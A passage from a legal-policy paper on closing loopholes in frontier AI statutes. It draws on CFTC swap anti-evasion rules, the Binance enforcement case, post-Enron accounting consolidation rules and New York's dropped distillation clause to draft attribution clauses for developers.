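One party to a swap may not know that the other is evading the rules. A currency spot trade, which the parties settle almost at once, is not a swap, while a currency forward settles later and may have to be reported. In an example from the CFTC, two firms agree on a forward but speed up its settlement so that they can falsely call it a spot trade and avoid reporting it. The rule treats the trade as a swap, and both firms may face sanctions. If the firm responsible for reporting gave the other a false reason for the faster settlement, only the firm that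 lied is at risk of sanctions.

When one party to a trade has deceived the other to evade the swaps law, the CFTC applies that law only to the evader for that trade, but treats similar future trades as swaps for both parties. In AI, the deceived party might be a data centre that rented out its chips or a customer that licensed the finished model. Neither should owe a penalty for a plan it knew nothing about, but after a public finding, the data centre could reasonably be required to ask more questions about the next similar booking.

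Firms must register with the CFTC once their swap dealing or positions pass certain thresholds. Evasive trades count toward these thresholds for any party that meant to evade, and even a single trade can count, since the agency does not require a pattern. Otherwise a firm that had disguised most of its business could be penalized for the one trade the agency found and still claim to be too small to register. An AI statute needs the same kind of rule. If the regulator attributes a model to the developer that arranged its training, that developer should also count as a frontier developer, with the heavier duties if its revenue exceeds $500 million.

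### Certified products and rulings in advance

A trading platform registered with the CFTC can give traders certainty by certifying that a new product complies with the law or by asking the agency to approve it. In the CFTC's view, traders who then use the product are not engaging in evasion, but the platform is liable if its certification is false. This puts the risk on the platform, which designed the product and could lose its registration.

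The certificate may involve little scrutiny. For contracts on the outcome of events, for example, a platform need only file it one business day before trading begins, according to Morris (2026), in *The Desk*, a law firm's newsletter. The agency that accepts or approves a classification may also change its position later. In May 2026 the CFTC approved a Bitcoin "perpetual", a contract with no expiry date, as a futures contract, although in 2023 it had obtained a court order finding that similar contracts on another exchange were swaps. CME Group sued in June 2026, arguing that crypto perpetuals are swaps and that the agency had departed from its earlier position without admitting it.

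The other way is to ask for a ruling under rule 1.8, which lets anyone ask the CFTC and the SEC whether an instrument is a swap. The applicant must describe the instrument's terms and economic purpose and give its own analysis. The agencies have 120 days from a complete request to issue a joint answer, which they publish promptly so that one firm does not learn the legal position before its competitors. Under a similar process for AI, a developer might hesitate to reveal an unreleased model, and each ruling would take up expert time at the regulator.

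### The Binance case

The rules took effect in October 2012, but the CFTC did not bring a charge under rule 1.6 until March 2023, when it sued the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, its founder Changpeng Zhao and its former compliance chief Samuel Lim. *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham Regarding Binance Consent Orders* (Pham, 2023) and *Remarks of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (McGinley, 2024) both describe the case as the first use of the rule. Reported cases under the other anti-evasion rules are hard to find.

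In June 2019 Binance announced in its terms of use that it could not serve Americans, but the following January about 19.9 percent of its customers were in the United States. *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, includes findings on how they stayed. Binance claimed to block American internet addresses, but its website only asked visitors to click a button confirming that they were not American. It published a guide to virtual private networks, which could hide a user's location. Staff helped valuable American clients open new accounts, some in the names of new shell companies, and a written policy set out how to transfer a client's privileges from the old account. Zhao had staff replace "U.S." with "UNKWN" in an internal database.

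Binance's corporate structure served the same purpose. Zhao ran the exchange through dozens of companies and treated its headquarters as wherever he happened to be. According to Johnson (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson in Support of the CFTC Complaint*, Zhao said at an internal meeting that this would "keep countries clean". The court found that Zhao had designed this structure to obscure who owned and controlled the exchange, and where it was.

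The charge ended in a settlement, and in December 2023 the court entered an order finding that Binance and Zhao had violated rule 1.6. They had consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings, except for facts they had admitted in related cases. The CFTC's *Federal Court Enters Order Against Binance and Former CEO, Zhao* (2023) reports that Binance had to give up $1.35 billion in fees and pay a penalty of the same size, while Zhao paid $150 million. Lim paid $1.5 million under a separate order, which found that he had also violated rule 1.6 himself.

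The case shows that a regulator can prove wilful evasion if executives write down their plans. It is weaker evidence that the rule was necessary. The evasion charge was one of seven, and the order set a single penalty for all of them. Most of the others were for unregistered trading, inadequate supervision and missing identity checks. Johnson notes that one of the main charges, over unregistered futures trading, required no proof of intent. Binance would probably have faced a very large penalty even without rule 1.6.

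The settlement also left open whether a company evades the law by moving abroad because American rules are expensive. *CFTC's First Use of Dodd–Frank Anti-Evasion Authority* (Meister, Michael and colleagues, 2023) discusses this issue. Binance was an easy case because it claimed to have left the American market while keeping its American customers. An exchange that really turned Americans away would have had a much better defence. Similarly, a developer that moves its whole business abroad and serves nobody in California is in a different position from the developer in case 3, which moves only the legal identity of the trainer and keeps the model.

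McGinley promised to use rule 1.6 again where appropriate, but the CFTC does not appear to have brought a second case under it. FIA (2026), a trade association for the futures industry, counts 58 enforcement actions by the agency in fiscal 2024 but only 11 after 20 January 2025, when the administration changed. The agency has lost a fifth of its staff and has no enforcement lawyers left in Chicago, where it sued Binance.

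In March 2026 the CFTC settled with the operator of KuCoin, another foreign exchange, for $500,000. KuCoin had let about 1.54 million American users trade, and Orrick's *CFTC obtains $500K penalty against digital asset exchange operator* (2026) describes the violation as a failure to register. Lowenstein's *CFTC Settles with KuCoin for $500,000 Despite Alleged Anti-Money Laundering Violations* reports that KuCoin had earned roughly $110 million in fees from those users, though a related criminal settlement had already cost it far more than the CFTC's penalty.

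Even the one completed case has lost some of its force. Binance and Zhao had promised not to deny the findings in public, but Morris reports that the CFTC announced in June 2026 that it would no longer enforce such promises. In fourteen years, no contested judgment seems to have explained what wilful evasion means under rule 1.6. The CFTC chose to judge each case on its facts, but there have been almost no cases for a cautious firm to learn from.

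### Wilful, knowing, reckless or no fault

The choice of mental state affects case 3 only if the evidence leaves room for doubt. Suppose the regulator has already shown that the foreign company was a front for the American developer, and consider four versions of what it finds in the developer's files:

- In the first, an email explains that the company exists so that the developer will not count as the trainer.
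- In the second, a memo recommends the plan because it saves on tax, and notes that it will also remove the safety duties.
- In the third, a lawyer warned that the plan might count as a disguise, and the executives went ahead without looking into it.
- In the fourth, nobody thought about the AI statute at all.

| What the regulator must prove | Email stating the purpose | Memo noting the effect | Warning ignored | Statute never considered |
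|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the plan was unlawful | Not from the email alone | No | No | No |
| Purpose of avoiding a duty | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain | No |
| Knowledge that the plan removed a duty | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | No |
| Recklessness about whether the plan was a disguise | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Nothing about state of mind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The strictest standard gives the developer an easy defence. An anti-evasion clause is new and deliberately somewhat vague, so a developer could often claim it believed its plan was lawful, and a favourable legal opinion would support that claim.

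A standard based on knowledge of the effect has the opposite defect. It would cover nearly every careful developer, because any company that can afford a run above the threshold has lawyers who know where the threshold is. It might also spare a developer that never asked for advice, and it would encourage companies to keep their lawyers away from engineering decisions, which a safety regulator would not want.

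A recklessness standard avoids some of this. The regulator would have to show that the developer was aware of a substantial risk that its arrangement was a disguise and went ahead anyway. Showing that the developer knew about the threshold would not be enough. A developer that deliberately avoided finding out could still be liable, provided there was some warning on record.

A no-fault standard covers all four versions. A fine seems harsh in the fourth, where the developer meant no harm and overlooked a legal detail. If the developer only has to publish a report about a model of 3 × 10^26 operations, the standard is quite reasonable, because the public needs that report as much in the fourth version as in the first. No single standard is best for both fines and reporting duties, so a drafter should decide on the consequences before choosing a standard.

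### Covering the model or punishing the developer

The swaps rules contain two kinds of remedy. Recharacterisation treats the arrangement as what it really is, so that the ordinary law applies. Punishment is a fine or a ban for the person who evaded the law. Rule 1.3 provides for recharacterisation, while rule 1.6 provides for both.

Punishment alone is a poor remedy for evading a safety law. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million for using an interim owner, and the sale went ahead. If the developer in case 3 were only fined, its model would remain in use with no transparency report and no duty to report incidents.

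Recharacterisation deals with this, but it raises a problem of timing. The CFTC considers an evasive swap to have been subject to the law from the start, so the evader has already broken the rules on reporting, record-keeping and clearing when the agency discovers it. If an AI statute worked in the same way, a developer would learn on the same day that it was covered and that it had missed every deadline. A no-fault rule would then punish honest mistakes after all. The solution is to give developers a period to comply after the finding, and to impose liability for missed deadlines only on those who were at fault. This works for duties that can be performed late, such as publishing a report, but not for a duty to assess a model before the public starts using it.

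The two remedies also deter evasion better together than alone. In the earlier invented example, the duties cost $10 million and rearranging to escape them costs $2 million. Suppose the penalty rises to $10 million, and a regulator has a 60 percent chance of showing that an arrangement is a disguise and a 30 percent chance of showing this and also proving intent or recklessness.

If the statute requires proof of fault before restoring the duties or imposing a penalty, the developer expects to save $7 million (70 percent of $10 million) and pay $3 million in penalties (30 percent of $10 million). The expected gain is $4 million, twice what the rearrangement costs, so evasion is profitable. If the statute restores the duties without proof of fault but has no penalty, the developer expects to save 40 percent of $10 million, which is again $4 million. If the statute restores the duties without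 proof of fault and also penalises developers that were at fault, the expected gain falls to $1 million, and evasion is no longer profitable.

This depends on the size of the penalty. With a single penalty of $1 million, as under the California law, the expected gain in the combined version would be $3.7 million. Doubling the maximum penalty, as Congress did for swap dealers who evade clearing, would reduce that gain only to $3.4 million. A legislature that wants the penalty to deter should tie it to the developer's gain or revenue.

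### Wording, and the verdict on case 3

Subsection (5) of the clause for contrived arrangements is already a form of recharacterisation. The following subsections would add a purpose test for training by someone else, and set out the consequences:

> (6) If a developer has another person train a model for it, subsection (1)(c) is also satisfied where the developer chose that person, or the place of training, in order to avoid a duty under this Act.
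>
> (7) The form, name and documents of an arrangement are evidence of what it is, but they are not conclusive.
>
> (8) Except under subsection (6), the regulator need not prove the developer's state of mind to apply subsection (5). The developer has 60 days from the regulator's finding to perform any duty already due.
>
> (9) A developer is liable for the deadlines it missed before the finding, and for a further penalty of up to [amount], only if it:
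>
> (a) used an abusive arrangement in order to avoid a duty; or
>
> (b) consciously disregarded a substantial risk that its arrangement was abusive.
>
> (10) A developer does not meet either condition in subsection (9) merely because it knew of the threshold or considered the cost of compliance.
>
> (11) Subsection (9) does not apply if the developer gave the regulator a full and accurate account of the arrangement before training began.
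>
> (12) A person who did not know the facts that made an arrangement abusive owes no duty or penalty because of it.

Subsection (11) relies on a distinction in the IRS manual, which the CFTC quoted in its release. People who avoid tax disclose what they did, while people who evade it conceal or misrepresent it. A developer that discloses its plan can still be subject to the duties, but it loses little by being honest, and the regulator learns of the arrangement before the model exists. Canada's tax rule similarly removes the penalty for a taxpayer who discloses.

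The clause already covered case 3 as originally described, but subsection (6) adds a second way to prove it, so the regulator can show either that creating the foreign company was an abnormal step or that the developer did it to avoid a duty. The American developer then counts as having trained the model itself and owes the duties that follow. Because it meant to avoid those duties, it is also liable for every deadline it missed.

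In the doubtful version, where the foreign company has its own engineers or cheap electricity, the regulator has to rely on subsection (6) and prove purpose. It might do so from the sequence of events, for example if the developer had reserved chips in Texas and cancelled the booking a week after receiving legal advice about the threshold. Without such evidence, the developer owes nothing under this clause. That result is tolerable, because a purpose test that didn't require such evidence would also catch companies that train abroad simply because it is cheaper.

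The clause also does not cover a developer that licenses a model from a foreign laboratory that was going to build it anyway, because the model was not trained for the licensee. The laboratory may itself be a frontier developer if the state's law applies to it, but enforcing the law against it could be difficult. Even the CFTC (2023), a federal agency, needed help in the Binance case, and it thanked regulators in the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, Singapore and the United Kingdom when it announced the charges. A state attorney general would probably find it harder to get such help, which is a practical reason to place the duties in case 3 on the American developer.

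## Attributing a model to whoever controls its developer: consolidation after Enron

In case 4, a company with $10 million in revenue trains a model that a firm with $2 billion in revenue funds and directs. The firm owns no shares in the company, and the heavier duties apply only if the law adds their revenues together. Accountants face a similar problem when they must decide whose accounts should show the debts of a company that another company controls but doesn't own. They once relied on a numerical threshold, and the energy company Enron planned around it.

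### Three percent of outside money

A parent company publishes consolidated accounts, which combine its assets, debts and profits with those of its subsidiaries. Usually a company is a subsidiary if the parent holds most of its votes. That test works badly for a special purpose entity, which a sponsor sets up for a single task such as owning a building or a pool of loans. The entity's founding documents may settle nearly every decision in advance, leaving little to vote on.

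Under the American rules of the 1990s, the sponsor could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled it and had invested an amount equal to at least 3 percent of the entity's assets. The owner's money had to stay at risk. The sponsor could lend or guarantee the other 97 percent.

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, formed a $500 million investment partnership called JEDI. They controlled it jointly, so Enron left JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to move into a larger partnership and needed someone to buy its share of JEDI for $383 million. With Enron's help, an Enron employee named Michael Kopper set up a company called Chewco to buy it. The money came from three places:

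- Barclays Bank lent $240 million, which Enron guaranteed.
- JEDI itself advanced $132 million.
- Chewco's owners put in $11.5 million, almost exactly 3 percent of the total.

Kopper contributed only $125,000 of the owners' money. Enron could not find an outside investor for the rest, so Barclays lent $11.4 million to two shell companies behind Chewco. The documents called these loans "certificates" and the interest "yield", which let the bank treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as an owner's investment. Barclays also required $6.6 million in cash collateral, which JEDI supplied. Even if the loans counted as an owner's investment, only about $4.9 million, or 1.3 percent, was at risk.

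Enron (2001) announced in November 2001 that it should have consolidated three entities. Correcting the accounts for Chewco and a related partnership added $711 million to Enron's reported debt for 1997 and $628 million for 2000. The company filed for bankruptcy less than a month after the announcement.

Chewco was evasion because it broke the 3 percent rule. But with $11.5 million of genuine outside money and an independent manager, Enron could lawfully have kept the same debt off its books while guaranteeing most of it. In a report to Congress, SEC staff cite the bankruptcy examiner's estimate that Enron had $22.1 billion of debt in 2000 but reported only $10.2 billion, after hiding the rest through all its structured deals and aggressive accounting.

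### From bearing losses to holding power

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting standards, responded in January 2003 with Interpretation No. 46 (FIN 46), which it revised that December as FIN 46(R). The rules applied to "variable interest entities", which have too little of their owners' money to support themselves, or whose owners lack the usual power, losses or gains. According to IAS Plus' *FASB adopts new VIE (ex-SPE) consolidation rules*, the rules raised the 3 percent threshold to 10 percent, and an auditor still had to assess whether an entity above 10 percent had enough of its owners' money. Ratcliffe, an accountant who wrote a guide to the revised rule, warns that 10 percent is not a safe harbour.

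Under FIN 46(R), the company that bore most of an entity's expected losses, or received most of its expected gains, had to consolidate it. If one company bore most of the losses and another received most of the gains, the one bearing the losses consolidated the entity. projectfinance.law's *New Rules For Off-Balance-Sheet Financing* points out that if no company had a majority of either, none consolidated it. The reform therefore replaced one percentage threshold with another, and a sponsor could plan around 50 percent.

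FASB changed the test again in June 2009 with Statement No. 167, or FAS 167. FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009) sets out both versions side by side. A company now consolidates a variable interest entity if it has:

- the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance; and
- an obligation to bear losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

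FASB illustrates the difference with an entity that raises $90 from very safe debt, $6 from riskier debt and $4 from its owners, and buys $100 of asset-backed securities. A manager chooses the securities and holds 35 percent of the owners' $4. An outside investor holds the other 65 percent but has a say only in administrative matters. The owners bear the first losses.

FASB gives the result only for the new test, but the percentages show what the old one would have required. The investor bears 65 percent of the expected losses, a probability-weighted measure of how far results may fall short, and the manager bears 35 percent. Under FIN 46(R) the investor therefore consolidates the whole entity, although it cannot choose any of the securities. The manager's performance fee might give it most of the gains, but the investor would still consolidate because losses take priority over gains. If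 the investor sells half its stake to a third party, the three owners bear 35, 32.5 and 32.5 percent of the losses. Nobody then bears more than half, so the manager consolidates if its fee and stake together bring it more than half of the gains, and otherwise nobody does. Under FAS 167 the manager consolidates whether or not the investor sells, because it directs the investments and has a significant interest in how they perform.

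FAS 167 also closes off several ways to hide power. A company has power even if it does not use it. In the example, the holders of the safest debt can dismiss the manager by majority vote, but FAS 167 disregards this right because no single holder can exercise it. A company must treat an employee's interest in an entity as its own, which would have covered Kopper's stake in Chewco. The same applies to the interests of anyone who received them as a loan or gift from the company, or who cannot operate without its financial support. Accountants must also disregard any term that has no substantive effect.

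The consolidation rules still leave a gap when two unrelated companies share power over an entity. If every important decision requires the consent of both, neither consolidates it. FASB's example is a drinks venture in which two companies each have half the votes and must agree on manufacturing and sales. Enron kept JEDI off its books in much the same way when CalPERS was its partner.

### How companies responded

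The SEC staff studied the filings of the 100 largest companies by market value and a random sample of 100 others. Only seven companies, all among the largest, had seen or expected a material effect on their accounts from FIN 46 or 46(R). The 200 companies consolidated $208 billion of assets in variable interest entities, about 2 percent of their total assets, but most filings did not show whether the new rule was the reason.

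Subramaniam and Mark (2010), in *An evaluation of the FIN 46R consolidation standard*, also found that the rule had little effect on financial statements, with most of the effect in finance and energy production. They used bond yields to check whether investors saw the companies as riskier once the hidden debts became visible, and found corporate risk largely unaffected. They concluded that the rule was not entirely effective at reducing off-balance-sheet financing.

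A small effect on the accounts could mean that most companies had little to hide, or that those with the most to hide rearranged their affairs before the rule applied. There is good evidence that banks sponsoring commercial-paper conduits rearranged theirs. These conduits were special purpose entities that sold short-term debt to investors and used the money to finance other companies. The volume of this debt began to decline when FASB first proposed FIN 46, mainly because North American banks sponsored less of it. Banks also paid for costly restructurings to avoid consolidating their conduits. A study that counted only what later appeared on balance sheets would miss both responses.

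Seven large companies in the SEC staff's sample also mentioned restructurings. The staff considered some substantive and others less so, and argued that a company that really gives up control has improved its accounts even if it consolidates nothing. An AI regulator should take the same view of a funder that gives up its say over a model.

Companies applied FAS 167 from the start of 2010, together with a related standard that ended an exemption for certain loan trusts. Citigroup reported about $137 billion of additional assets as a result. The total assets of Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company, rose from less than $1 trillion to more than $3 trillion because it brought onto its balance sheet home loans that it had guaranteed but held in separate trusts. These amounts are far larger than anything the SEC staff found after FIN 46, though it is hard to say how much came from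 the power test and how much from the end of the exemption.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

AI companies now use separate entities to finance data centres. Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books* describes the Hyperion project in Louisiana as a turning point in large technology companies' use of such entities. In October 2025, Meta formed a joint venture for the project with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. According to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025), the funds own 80 percent of the roughly $27 billion project and Meta owns 20 percent. Verdict's *Meta, Blue Owl Capital create JV for Hyperion data centre campus* reports that Blue Owl put in about $7 billion in cash and that the venture paid Meta a one-off $3 billion.

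Meta will rent the entire campus, initially for four years, with options to extend. It also guaranteed the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and certain conditions apply, it must pay the venture an amount based on what the campus is then worth, up to a cap. This guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). The arrangement also kept the debt off Meta's books.

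Meta accepts that the venture is a variable interest entity but has concluded that it does not have to consolidate it. In February 2026, Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* reported that Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, had highlighted this judgment in the annual report, and called this a rare warning. That overstates it, because American auditors have to describe the judgments they found hardest to audit, whether or not they disagree with them. Critics do disagree with Meta's conclusion, and *"Implicit Guarantee" but "Not Consolidated"!* argues that Meta's claim to lack control contradicts what it can actually do, even though Blue Owl controls the venture's board.

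One of FASB's examples is fairly close to Hyperion. An entity borrows $950, raises $50 from its owners, and buys a property for a single tenant. The tenant guarantees part of the property's value, has an option to buy it at a fixed price, and maintains it. The tenant must consolidate the entity because its use and care of the property affect the property's value and it bears most of the risk. Meta also rents the whole property, guarantees part of its value, and manages it. But the owners in FASB's example cannot direct anything, while Blue Owl controls a board, and no fixed-price option appears in the public descriptions of Hyperion.

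Meta's economic stake is clearly large, so the dispute is about who has power. Meta has a strong claim to be in charge if the most important decisions are about running the campus, as does Blue Owl if they are about financing it, selling it or finding a new tenant. Even after sixteen years of use, and with a large auditor checking the result, the test leaves considerable room for judgment.

Hyperion would not help Meta escape an AI statute, because a company that trains a model in a rented building is still its developer. But the financing shows how hard it would be for a regulator to work out who directs a small company's training run, especially if the company has no auditor.

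### What the AI statutes have now

California's SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates toward the $500 million threshold. It defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The statute does not define "control", but American securities rules define it as the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, contract or other means. A court might adopt the same definition, in which case an affiliate would not have to own shares.

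Even this broad meaning leaves some doubt about case 4, because the firm directs one project, while control in the securities rules concerns the management of a whole company. There is little difference if the small company does nothing else, but if it also sells accounting software, it could argue that the firm controls the model without controlling the company.

New York requires large frontier developers to file a statement disclosing their owners. Gluck explains that a privately held developer must list everyone who has held at least 5 percent of it or its parent in the past five years, while a publicly held one must list only holders of 50 percent or more. A developer must renew the statement every two years and whenever ownership changes, and it can owe $1,000 a day if it fails to file or gives false information.

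These disclosures would not reveal the firm in case 4, because the firm owns nothing. The small company probably would not file either. Only large frontier developers must file, and the company counts as one only if somebody has already shown that the firm is its affiliate. New York could fix this by requiring every frontier developer to name anyone who paid for a substantial part of a training run.

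SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further in one respect. It would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure obstructed penalties, damages or court orders. This would have stopped a parent from leaving liability with an empty subsidiary. It would not have settled case 4, because it covered only companies that were already affiliates and dealt with who pays after a violation rather than who owes the duties. It also required proof of purpose, and the firm in case 4 may have funded the small company for ordinary commercial reasons.

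### Case 4 and its innocent neighbours

At the $100 million that Pistillo and Villalobos estimate for 10^26 operations, the training run in case 4 would cost about $300 million. That is thirty times the small company's annual revenue, so somebody else must have paid. This does not make the payer a controller, because new AI companies often spend far more than they earn. A useful test has to separate the firm in case 4 from at least three others that might put money into the same run:

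- A cloud supplier provides $250 million of computing on credit and can cut the developer off if it does not pay.
- An investor buys 15 percent of the shares and can veto a sale of the company.
- A customer pays $180 million in advance to use the finished model.

| | Majority ownership | Control, including by contract | Most of the losses or gains | Power and a significant stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
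| Firm in case 4 | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud supplier | No | No | Probably | No |
| Investor | No | No | No | No |
| Customer | No | No | Probably | No |

A test based on who bears most of the losses would do the most damage to innocent parties. If the model fails and the developer goes bankrupt, the cloud supplier could lose $250 million of the $300 million. FIN 46 caused similar problems. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, describes how a Californian utility had to consider whether it was the "owner" of seven small power plants because it bought much of their electricity, which federal law required it to do. The plants either ignored its requests for their accounts or refused them. Another company had to consolidate several independent dealerships because it had guaranteed their leases or given them longer to pay. Its finance chief then had to answer for financial controls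 that the company did not run.

The power test keeps the model from being attributed to the cloud supplier or the investor, because FASB treats rights like theirs as "protective". A lender can have the right to seize a company's assets after a default, or to block the sale of an important asset, without running the business. The customer also lacks power if it only has a right to use what the developer builds. The test would rightly treat a supplier differently if it held a board seat and approved each training plan.

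The firm in case 4 meets both parts of the power test because it directs the work and loses its money if the model fails. The two companies' combined revenue is $2.01 billion, above the $500 million threshold, so the small company is a large frontier developer. The result would be less clear if the firm did not direct the work and only promised another $50 million each time the model reached an agreed score. Investors often pay in stages, and the small company's engineers would still decide how to reach the score. But if the firm could stop paying whenever it disliked a decision, its lack of formal authority would matter little. FAS 167 treats an economic interest much larger than a party's stated power as a sign that the party may have more power than stated. A regulator could do the same and then look at who approved the training plan and the release date.

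### Adapting the test

The accounting test needs two changes before a legislature could use it. FAS 167 concerns the decisions that most affect an entity's economic performance, such as which loans to buy. An AI law is meant to address risk, so the relevant decisions are how to train, test, secure and release the model. A firm that decides who can download a model has more power over its risks than one that sets its price.

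The other change is to let companies that share power over a developer all count as its affiliates. FASB expects at most one company to consolidate an entity, since two companies should not both report the same assets as wholly theirs, though two companies can both be legally responsible for one report. If two firms, each with $2 billion, fund a developer equally and must both approve every important decision, neither would consolidate it, but an AI statute can treat both as affiliates. Otherwise a developer could avoid the heavier duties by adding a second funder with a veto.

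A clause could read:

> (1) A person is also a developer's affiliate for a model if, at any time between the start of training and the model's release, that person:
>
> (a) had the power to direct the decisions that most affect the model's risks, such as how to train, test, secure and release it; and
>
> (b) bore a substantial part of the model's cost, or had a right to a substantial part of its revenue or use.
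>
> (2) Power may come from shares, a contract, funding or established practice. It counts even if the person never used it, or could use it only with the consent of others who shared it.
>
> (3) A person does not have power merely because it can:
>
> (a) withhold money, computing or services after a breach of contract;
>
> (b) veto a sale of the developer or a similar change that affects its investment; or
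>
> (c) delay or prevent a release on safety grounds.
>
> (4) A person's powers and interests include those of its employees, and those that anyone else acquired with a loan or gift from it.
>
> (5) A company that includes a developer in its consolidated accounts is the developer's affiliate.
>
> (6) A term that has no substantive effect on anyone's power, costs or benefits does not count.
>
> (7) If the developer fails to perform a duty under this Act, any affiliate under subsection (1) is jointly liable.

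Subsection (3)(c) exists because a careful investor may ask for the right to stop a dangerous release, and lawyers would advise against asking if that right made the investor an affiliate. The exception could also hide real control, for instance if a funder cited safety to block every release until the developer changed a product feature. The word "merely" lets a regulator consider how the funder has used its veto.

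Subsection (5) lets the regulator rely on work that auditors have already done. The firm in case 4 might well have to consolidate the small company under FAS 167, since the company cannot finance itself and the firm pays for and directs its main activity. The subsection works in only one direction. A firm that leaves the developer out of its accounts can still be an affiliate, because accountants and AI regulators measure power over different things.

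The clause covers case 4 without proof that anyone meant to avoid the law. The small company must then publish a safety framework and perform the other duties of a large frontier developer, and the firm is liable if the small company does not. The small company may not know the firm's revenue, so the law should require a funder to tell the developer, on request, whether its revenue is above the threshold. The utility in California had no right to such information and could not find out whether it was responsible for the power plants.

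A firm can still escape the clause by giving up its say over training, testing, security and release. That would be a real change of position rather than an evasion, because the firm would have paid $300 million for a model whose risks somebody else manages. FASB's standard exempts non-profit bodies, except where a business uses one like a variable interest entity to circumvent the rules. New York could close a related loophole by adding the same exception to its exemption for university research, in case a company pays a university to train a model for it.

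### Regulating the company instead of the model

All of these tests start with a particular model and then identify the company responsible. Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, propose starting with the company in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would impose duties on developers that meet a test of size or activity, such as spending on AI research and development, regardless of how much compute any single model used.

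The case for regulating companies rather than individual models rests partly on the weaknesses of compute thresholds and partly on where the risks come from. Poor security, careless internal use of models and weak oversight are features of a company, so a rule that applies to one model at a time may not address them.

This approach would remove much of the incentive for technical avoidance. A large developer could not avoid its duties by dividing its compute between two models, as in case 2, or by releasing only a distilled student, as in case 5, because those duties would not depend on either model's operation count. A spending test also has an advantage over a revenue test in case 4, because the firm itself spends the $300 million on research, even though another company does the work. That spending could count toward the firm's total without any finding about control. Whether it would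 be enough depends on the threshold the legislature set.

The company's boundaries would matter even more, however, if size were the only trigger. Under the state laws, the affiliate rule decides only whether the small company in case 4 owes the heavier duties. Under a size-only law, a developer that successfully divided its spending among several companies would owe nothing, so the law would need an affiliate rule at least as strong as the one above.

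A size test also does little about a small company with a dangerous model. The newcomer in case 6 used 8 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $80 million on the same estimate, to match the capability of a larger rival's distilled student. It has no hidden parent or funder, so a law that applied only to large companies would not cover it, even with a perfect rule on affiliates.

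## Writing a clause for models of equivalent capability

None of the clauses drafted so far covers the efficient newcomer's model in case 6 or the distilled student in case 5. Both are capability-equivalent models, meaning that they stay below the compute threshold but perform about as well as models above it.

Three kinds of clause could cover models of equivalent capability. A derivation clause covers any model made from a covered model. A performance clause covers any model that performs as well as a covered one. A designation power lets an authority name a particular model as covered. New York legislators put a derivation clause in a bill and California legislators put a performance clause in another, but both later removed them. The EU has enacted a designation power.

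### New York's distillation clause

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. It also covered a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if that model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The bill defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

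This clause covers case 5. The teacher cost $300 million and the student $40 million, at Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate of $100 million for 10^26 operations, so each exceeds its cost limit. Before releasing the student, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, keep records of its tests and put safeguards in place.

But the wording would have been easy to evade. A student as large as its teacher is not "smaller". A developer could use reinforcement learning, with the teacher grading the student's answers, and argue that this is not supervised learning. The teacher itself had to exceed 10^26 operations, so a student's own student was outside the clause. The bill also counted only the cost of the final training run, and a developer that fine-tuned an existing model on a teacher's answers might spend far less than $5 million.

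The clause was weakest against companies that did not count as large developers. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that legislators included it to reach companies such as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. But the duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. Gluck notes that this requirement narrowed the clause's reach. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, so it could have paid for seventeen such runs without reaching $100 million. The clause would have worked better against companies that distil their own models, which is common. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples.

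New York dropped the clause as part of a larger bargain, and no public explanation addresses distillation specifically. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with the text of California's SB 53, which has no such clause. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls the proposal a complete rewrite, although legislators won back some provisions. According to National Law Review, the aim was "a unified benchmark" with California.

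MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that a New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it. The text Hochul signed in December 2025 therefore still contained the distillation clause, which DLA Piper (2025) describes. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amending act removed the clause, and that act was signed on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, about a week before the amending act was signed. Nobody had time to test the clause, so its removal is poor evidence that it was unworkable.

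### How much a student inherits, and how to prove it

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 reasoning model shows how hard it is to apply the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities". The company used R1 to prepare about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned several smaller open models on them. One of these, a Qwen model from Alibaba, had 32 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion.

| Test | Teacher (R1) | Student (32 billion parameters) | Student's score as a share of the teacher's |
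|---|---|---|---|
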